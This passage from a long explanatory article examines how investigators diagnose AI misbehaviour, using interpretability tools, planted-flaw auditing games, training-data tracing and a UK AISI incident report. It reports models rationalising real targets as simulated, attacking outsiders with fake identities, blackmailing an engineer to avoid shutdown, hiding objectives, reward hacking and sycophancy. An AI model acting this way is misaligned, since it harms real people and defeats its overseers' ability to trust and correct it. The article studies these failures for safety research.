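0.40 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.4

A model that doesn't mention cheating is only modestly less likely to have cheated. An excuse is harder to assess than silence, because a statement such as "this is a simulation" could reflect the model's calculation or merely justify carrying on.

A model may be unable to report some of its calculation. A one-line summary on RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed that relays Anthropic's interpretability research, describes a July 2026 finding that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If that is right, even a completely honest model could give only a partial account of why it acted.

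### The readings from Mythos 5

Anthropic applied two of these tools, an NLA and the template lens (T-lens), to the Mythos 5 transcript. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means that the model's state resembles its average state just before "perhaps" appears.

In sentences where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the T-lens gave raised scores to words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, though the model hadn't written any hedging words there. The rate in similar control sentences was 8.2%. The raised scores might be a trace of unspoken doubt, but if the control is fair, about seven in ten of the raised positions would have occurred anyway (8.2 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 0.71). Words like "probably" also fit naturally in a sentence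 about whether something is simulated, so the scores may reflect the subject as much as any doubt.

The NLA result looks more striking. The NLA indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic excluded cases where nearby text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, since the NLA might have just reflected that text. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real page with a button to pay one dollar.

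"Real" is ambiguous here. A real payment page could belong to an actual company, or it could just be one that has loaded properly and works. NLAs also produce made-up details. Without a similar count for actions where the question of simulation never arose, it is hard to say how many of the 44 are errors.

Anthropic calls the two results only weakly suggestive and inconclusive by themselves. It offers a harmless explanation for a third result, from follow-up questions researchers put to paused copies of the model. For 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly described rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model had just argued in writing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task, so the NLA may have been describing the text accurately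 without revealing any hidden motive.

Anthropic's researchers asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The NLA repeatedly indicated rationalisation in ten of the 210. It did not reliably indicate rationalisation in the comparison group, the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

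That result would be expected if the NLA were detecting real rationalisation. But if the comparison group was just the other 15 of the 225 answers, there would be a 48% chance of finding no such signals in it even if both groups had the same underlying rate (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48).

Even a reliable reading that Mythos 5 represented the internet as real would not explain the attack. To show that this representation influenced the attack, researchers would have to strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's actions changed, as they did with Texas. For now, the edited re-runs are much better evidence about the cause. The internal readings mainly help researchers judge whether the model's stated belief was sincere, which remains uncertain.

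### Models with known faults

The closest AI equivalent of a laboratory specimen broken under known loads is a planted-flaw model, because its makers know the fault in advance.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score other models' answers during training. These included a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. It also began to exploit some of the other five, such as a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just the behaviors it was trained on.

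Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task in earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data, which the public and most outside investigators don't have.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model knowing what to look for. They found a feature for the fictional biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one of the same sentences. Suppressing the features related to these biases cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

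When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph traced this answer mainly to routes that seemed to link recipes directly to chocolate, and only weakly to the bias features. Suppressing those features strongly enough still changed the answer to "vegetables". Training had apparently produced a general aim and a separate fixed habit, and either could lead the model to answer "Chocolate".

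### Can investigators find the fault without being told?

AI agents can repeat an auditing game from scratch, whereas human teams can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. One weakness was that it tended to fix on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

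Those agents could search the training data, but in the 2026 NLA experiments Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested agents that couldn't. According to Anthropic's account of the work, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, while those with other interpretability tools found it less than 3% of the time. This is an advance for cases where the relevant training data is rare or unavailable, but an investigator with the best of these tools would still usually fail.

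AuditBench tests many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It could then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

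| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to write the prompts and did not use the network's internal activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in the easiest group of models, but reduced it by more than three percentage points in the models with the strongest training against confessing.

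The internal information may still be useful to a more capable investigator, because the agent often failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. An SAE revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering caused a different problem by making models confess to faults they didn't have.

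In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) combined an agent with a human expert. Anthropic had trained three models to sabotage its own work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The expert correctly classified all five within two hours, mostly by reading the test conversations the agent had scored as most worrying. The agent's own reports and overall scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. However, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning.

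### Are planted faults like natural ones?

A laboratory fatigue test is simpler than service in an aircraft, but the crack grows by the same process. A model with a planted flaw may resemble a naturally faulty one only in its behaviour. Developers plant the flaw with a short course of training designed to produce it, while a natural fault may emerge from very long training on other things. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training to plant a flaw changes a small, readable part of the network, which could make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones.

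Their own results suggest that the details of the training matter. They planted the same behaviours in two ways, with documents describing the behaviour and with conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Across all the tools, agents found the fault in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest, which used a different planting method and a different concealment method. If such changes can more than halve the success rate for the same behaviours, success on planted faults is a poor guide to success on natural ones.

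Some evidence suggests that the methods also work on natural faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLAs showed the model representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, sometimes without any obvious clue in the prompt. In one case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the word was changed to champagne. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a particular kind of faulty training data, which they later found.

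No one had planted this fault, and the researchers didn't know the answer when they made the readings. The case is also a published success, and investigators can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many similar readings failed.

Researchers can also test a reading without a planted fault, by changing something that ought to affect it. Anthropic reports that NLAs showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same. The readings also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from representing a test. They therefore seem to show whether suspicion is higher or lower, but not its absolute level. A reading of 26% doesn't mean that the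 model put the chance of a test at 26%.

### Does a finding carry over to another model?

A fractographer who has learned to recognise dimples in one ductile metal can recognise them in many others, because the same process forms them. Features found in one AI model may not carry over to another, because each model's training produces its own arrangement of numbers. For example, feature 4,000 in one model's SAE does not correspond to feature 4,000 in another's. Researchers generally have to build new tools for each model and look for the concept again.

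Researchers sometimes find the same mechanism in a later model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the word "rabbit" before starting the second line of a couplet. The 2026 experiment on Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, used the same couplet and a different method, and found the same kind of planning at the same point. This is good evidence that the mechanism can recur, but both models come from the same company. The couplet had also been public for some time, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data.

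A tool built for one model can also work on its close relatives. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE that another company had built for the original Llama model. On one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the SAE raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. But it helped little overall, so even moderate further training may limit what an existing SAE can reveal.

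Other results suggest that models differ in more than their numbering. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the same idea in several languages. Such features were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, so a feature that an investigator relies on in a large model may have no clear counterpart in a small one. Even in Haiku, they found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the tool may have missed the plan.

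The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the hidden objective, the output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the network referred to reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through referred to individual habits, such as chocolate, but not the aim behind them. An investigator who used only the later layer might have concluded that the model had many unrelated quirks. An examiner with a fatigue crack can follow the lines back to where they converge, but an investigator has no general rule for where to look in the next model.

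## Can a behaviour be traced to something in training?

Interpretability methods examine a finished model. To learn why the model was liable to fail, investigators also have to study how its developer made it. The cause might be a reward that favoured the wrong answers, a batch of misleading text, or training that the developer left out. Developers usually have to investigate this themselves because they hold the records.

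### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

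OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It lists several changes in the update, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

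Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 2 points, and each of two changes adds 1.2 points in favour of flattery. The honest answer's lead is then

with one change: 2 − 1.2 = 0.8

with both changes: 2 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.4

With both changes in place, flattery receives more reward, so training makes it more likely. Both are contributing factors by ICAO's test, since removing either would have prevented the failure, but calling one of them the root cause would be arbitrary.

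The best evidence in OpenAI's account is that the earlier version gave more balanced answers, so the cause almost certainly lay in the update. OpenAI called the rest of its explanation an "early assessment", and it did not report retraining the model with one change left out. The three changes it named allow eight combinations, of which OpenAI had already tried five: none of the changes, each one separately, and all three together. A full test would also have needed the three versions that left out a single change, and a measurement of sycophancy in all eight. OpenAI's pre-release tests had no specific check for sycophancy. The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, but OpenAI did not isolate its effect. It had even less evidence about memory, which seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases but not in general.

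### Four ways to look for a cause

An investigator with access to a developer's records has four main methods.

| Method | What it can show | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare saved checkpoints | When the behaviour appeared | Low, if the developer kept them |
| Search the training records | Whether training contained or rewarded open examples of it | Moderate, since people or models have to read a lot |
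| Estimate the influence of single examples | Which examples probably mattered most | High, and someone has to check the estimates |
| Retrain with one thing changed | Whether that thing contributed | Highest, especially with repeated runs |

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used all four on OLMo 3, an open model with a fault similar to GPT-4o's. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, objected to its answers in 11 different wordings, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

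Tests of the checkpoints showed that the model gave in 12% of the time after learning from example answers and 32% after the next stage of training, and that the rate then stayed about the same. When a behaviour appears once and persists, investigators can quickly find where it began by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range that remains. Searching 64 checkpoints this way takes six tests. But the search finds only when the behaviour appeared, and a great deal happens in one stage of training. An earlier stage may also have made the model more likely to react badly to a later one.

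OLMo 3's sycophancy rose during a training stage that used about 260,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, training made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Blank and colleagues searched these pairs for examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn. In 11 of these, a user corrected a fact, but none showed the model giving in. They then used a probe to rank the pairs by their likely influence and removed up to 60,000 of them, which had little effect.

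Retraining was much more informative. In about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 apparently learned that difference from their answers on other subjects.

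The swap shows that the contrast between the two sets of answers was responsible, but it doesn't fully establish which part of the contrast mattered. In 15 experiments with different pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so some other difference between large and small models may have contributed.

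### Estimating what one example did

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. For a set of 5,900 examples, that means 5,900 training runs, or 70,800 if each test needs 12 runs to average out chance. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient is a list of the small adjustments to the weights that would make a particular output more likely. An investigator calculates one gradient for the training example (g₁) and one for the unwanted behaviour (g₂), and compares their directions:

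similarity = (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| × |g₂|)

A result near 1 means training on the example pushes the weights towards the behaviour, and a result near −1 means it pushes them away. More elaborate versions also account for how changes to different weights interact, which takes much more computation.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such estimates by retraining. A model trained on 5,900 examples of bad careers advice gave harmful answers to a range of other questions 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence cut it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

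So the estimates were informative, but no single small group of examples was responsible. A random 5% of the advice produced roughly the full effect, so many examples were interchangeable. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. A ranking calculated for one model worked less well on another and did not explain why the top examples mattered.

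Tracing a behaviour is harder in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training examples as it trains. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so that the source of the behaviour was known. The usual methods seemed to find the responsible training steps at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking the steps only by the size of their gradients, which ignores "QZXBT", did about as well, and in two of three runs it matched or beat the best of the other methods. Results for single attempts varied from run to run.

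Retraining did identify the cause. In a closely matched experiment, leaving out the rewarded attempts lowered the rate of "QZXBT" answers by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of random attempts did not change the rate. The test had only 20 questions, so the smallest drop, 15 points, is three answers, but the contrast is consistent. Without this check, an investigator relying on the gradient rankings could have blamed the wrong part of training.

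### Goblins and blackmail

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more thorough search than the one for GPT-4o, though for a sillier fault. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response as they were elsewhere:

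(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The personality's standing instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained the mentions of goblins and gremlins without any fault in training. So OpenAI compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, some that mentioned the creatures and some that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers that mentioned them. This is good evidence that the reward contributed to the behaviour, because each comparison used the same task.

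It is less clear how the habit spread to answers for people who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the instructions to answers without them, though something else in training could have raised both. OpenAI also found many goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, so training on models' own writing may have passed the habit on. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only the reward removed.

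Anthropic has used retraining to study a more serious fault. In a fictional test scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by accident, or the model might have generalised badly from other training. The third possibility is that safety training had a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AI.

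Anthropic's researchers now think the misconduct was largely due to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the model was then less inclined to behave like the character it had learned in safety training. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Later reinforcement learning did not undo such gains.

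This makes the gap a likely contributing factor, but a successful fix is weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from. Bicycle makers stopped cranks from breaking by adding metal, which would have worked whatever had started the cracks. To show that science fiction taught the model to blackmail, Anthropic would have to train a model from scratch without science fiction.

### The search in the Mythos 5 case

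After Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of its biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Reinforcement learning as a whole does not seem to have encouraged the habit. Anthropic used language models to search the training records for milder forms, in which Mythos 5 recognised a rule and then argued its way around it, most often on the grounds that the tests wouldn't check. These episodes made up 3.4% of the total early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. If training had rewarded the habit, it should normally have become more common.

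An average could hide a few bad tasks, and Anthropic found some. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or program was simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, paid with a colleague's card. It was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that long practice in simulated settings may make its models more likely to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

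This looks a lot like the later incident, but the figures are weak evidence of a link between them. In tasks of this kind, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late. Claude Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, yet it showed much less biased reasoning in Anthropic's stress tests, averaging about 1.7 against about 4 for Mythos 5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

Anthropic also had some evidence from retraining. The company uses "alignment environments", training tasks designed to teach limits. For example, it makes a task impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained a branch with more of these environments, starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, and compared it with the released model in 12 simulated scenarios.

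| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint where the branches separated | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Before the release, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these environments and one without. It suspected that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving the environments out was a mistake.

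By ICAO's test, their absence probably contributed to the fault, because the habit was weaker in the branch that had them. But their absence can't have started the habit, because the score was already 5.2 before the branches separated, and it then fell in both. The released model kept more of the existing habit, much as United 232's fan disk kept an existing crack that inspections had missed.

Even the contributing role is less certain than the table suggests. The released version's reward was also changed to penalise unnecessary questions to the user, which might make a model less inclined to ask whether it has permission. If the branches in the experiment also differed in this way, the environments may not account for all of the difference in their scores. Anthropic does not say that the branch that scored 2.8 was the version it had rejected, and it has since expanded its set of environments,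 so the early ones might have helped less. The scores also come from simulated tests, not from a repeat of the incident.

A different retraining experiment suggests reward hacking as a possible cause. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged this. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. Flawed environments can therefore produce this general kind of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they did so in Mythos 5.

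### Why reading the data may not be enough

For much of its search, Anthropic had models read training transcripts for signs of the fault. Two discoveries from 2025 show that training can change a model in ways a reader of the data would not expect.

In one experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. As Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A reviewer could have seen that the training code was insecure, but nothing in it mentioned enslaving humans. The effect did not appear when the prompts explained that the insecure code was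 for teaching, so it depended on what the code seemed to be for.

Later work suggests the effect is less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both very large. But Paulo and colleagues found it in every model they trained on bad advice, including some with only about a billion weights. Bad advice is closer to the test questions than bad code is, which may explain the difference.

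Schreiber and Goldstein also compared checkpoints. In one run, a model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant wider misalignment. The same examples could therefore produce a narrow fault or a broad one, depending on how long training continued. Small details of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the length of the answers explained most of the apparent cure that a few good examples produced almost at once.

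Researchers still disagree about why the effect happens. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think training strengthens a "misaligned persona" latent in the model, while others attribute the effect to the intent the data implies or to the training process itself. Without an agreed mechanism, an investigator can't reliably predict which data will cause the effect.

Data that looks good can be equally hard to judge. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in their tests. The trained model's misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

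The other discovery, subliminal learning, involves data with no visible connection to the behaviour. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the design that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the student about its favourite animal. In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

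The effect depended on the system prompt and on how the student was trained. When the system prompt was removed for the final question, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues had trained it with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA.

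That conclusion now seems too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a very small model after training all its weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models that started from different random weights and were trained on their text in a different order. Among the student models that beat every comparison model, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both ways.

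Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only these frequencies, the small models still showed 40% to 92% of the effect. A statistician might notice the odd frequencies but would have no obvious way to link them to an animal.

A record of where data came from may therefore be more useful than the data itself. Nobody would have found OLMo 3's sycophancy by reading the answers, but the names of the two models that wrote them were a strong clue. Staeves and colleagues sensibly list any system that generated training data among the evidence investigators should seek.

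### A visible flaw and a repeatable history

The investigators of United 232 could examine the brittle spot in the titanium where the crack began. Training, by contrast, spreads the effect of a single example over many of a model's weights, where it combines with the effects of millions of other examples. The same example may also matter a great deal to one model and little to another.

On the other hand, an AI developer can sometimes rerun part of training without a suspected cause, whereas nobody could remake the United disk without its flaw to see whether it would have lasted. If a suspect reward was added four-fifths of the way through training, a developer with a checkpoint from just before can repeat the last fifth without the reward and compare the two models.

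Repeating the training once may not be enough, because the result also depends on chance. Nautiyal trained the same small model three times with identical settings, and the three versions gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test questions. With that much variation, a developer would need about 16 runs with the suspect reward and 16 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points. A developer could afford that many runs of a small model, but hardly of one the size of Mythos 5.

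The checkpoint also has to come from before the fault. Mythos 5 already reasoned in a biased way when Anthropic started its branches, so finding the origin would require starting from an earlier checkpoint and repeating more of the training.

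## Do separate investigations of one AI incident agree?

Most of the evidence about why Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved comes from Anthropic, which built the model, but Anthropic's analysis of one incident can be checked against a separate one. In July 2026 Mythos 5 acted against outsiders during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of its behaviour.

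### What happened at the institute

UK AISI was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

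In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had not seen a model manipulate real people like this in any earlier incident or internal test.

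The institute accepts part of the responsibility. Some of its prompts mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, so the model could hardly succeed within the rules. This contributed but can't be the whole explanation, because an agent also misbehaved in some other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Two ways to restart the run

Both teams worked from the same transcripts, and a few researchers on each side could read them unredacted. The institute had the full chain of thought of every model it tested, including OpenAI's, but no information about how the developers had trained them. Anthropic also had Mythos 5's weights and training records.

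The attack was so long that the software replaced the model's history with a summary nine times, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's analysis, generated such a summary at the point where the model was about to submit its code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Some copies of the model resumed the task from this edited summary. Others answered questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

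Anthropic replayed the transcript itself, starting from early, middle and late points, and edited what the model had already read or written.

| | UK institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting point | Just before the model submitted its code | Before, during and late in the attack |
| Main edit | Up to 16 clarifications in the summary | Signs of real people or real harm in the transcript |
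| What it measured | Whether the attack continued, and what the model said when asked | Whether the attack began, and whether it stopped |
| Main result for Mythos 5 | With all 16 clarifications, the attack continued in 25 of 25 runs | The attack began in 83% of early replays, or 13% after the edit; later, the model stopped in 2%, or 5% after the edit |
| What stood in for the internet | Claude Opus 5 | A Claude model |

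At first sight the two sets of results conflict. Anthropic cut the attack rate from 83% to 13% with an edit about harm to real people, while the institute added 16 clarifications and saw no effect at all. The difference is probably due to timing. By the institute's restarting point, Mythos 5 had already opened an account and posted a harmful message to the project, so the fair comparison is with Anthropic's later replays, in which 5% stopped. If that rate also held in the institute's tests, the chance of seeing no stops in 25 runs would be

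0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that evidence of harm strongly affects Mythos 5 before it starts an attack but has very little effect once the attack is under way. Anthropic attributes this to momentum, which is also how it explained why reminders wore off in the package incident.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs, or 88%. In the package incident, Anthropic's reminder of the rules had stopped 90% of re-runs when nothing came after it. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since the standard 95% interval for the institute's result runs from about 70% to 96%. The model still carried on in three runs, which is worrying.

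### What the model said when asked

Once the summary contained about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's responses stated that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But copies that resumed the task from the same summary attacked as often as before.

Radar Digital reports this as the model recognising the harm and proceeding anyway, which is more than the experiment shows. One copy answered the question and a different copy attacked, and the second may never have considered the question. When models continued the attack, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 could work out the right answer when asked, but often didn't use it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks.

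Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the finding depends on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 usually gave reasons when it said that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged 15 kinds of these reasons clearly invalid. The most common, given in 90% of answers, was that an AI must maintain the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude's coding agent. Many human programmers have such a file because they use the agent. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This is circular because it assumes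 that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The model also took the year 2026 as a sign that the situation was fake, as it had in the package incident.

All the invalid reasons pointed towards a simulation rather than a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so a model could give plenty of good reasons for saying so but only bad ones for denying it. Mythos 5 might also tend to take its surroundings for a simulation whether or not that helps it. A useful test would be a task that the model can finish only if it treats its surroundings as real. If its reasoning is motivated, it should then give bad reasons for believing they are real.

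A second result is more persuasive. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, and gave more invalid reasons for saying so. The evidence did not shift to support this claim. Claude Opus 5, acting as a grader, judged that what the model saw during these runs counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 cases and supported a link in one. A fixed habit of seeing simulations would not explain the rise, but the growing record of the model's own attack might.

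The teams agree on the bias, but Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest, on what they say is indirect evidence, that training may have favoured models that reason this way because such reasoning helps them complete tasks. After the package incident, Anthropic searched the training records and found that milder forms of the habit had not become more common during reinforcement learning, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

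### Better behaviour or better detection of tests?

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic tested some of the same models in its simulated replication of the package incident, but it counted any severely harmful action, including lesser steps such as faking an identity.

| Model | Institute: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
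|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

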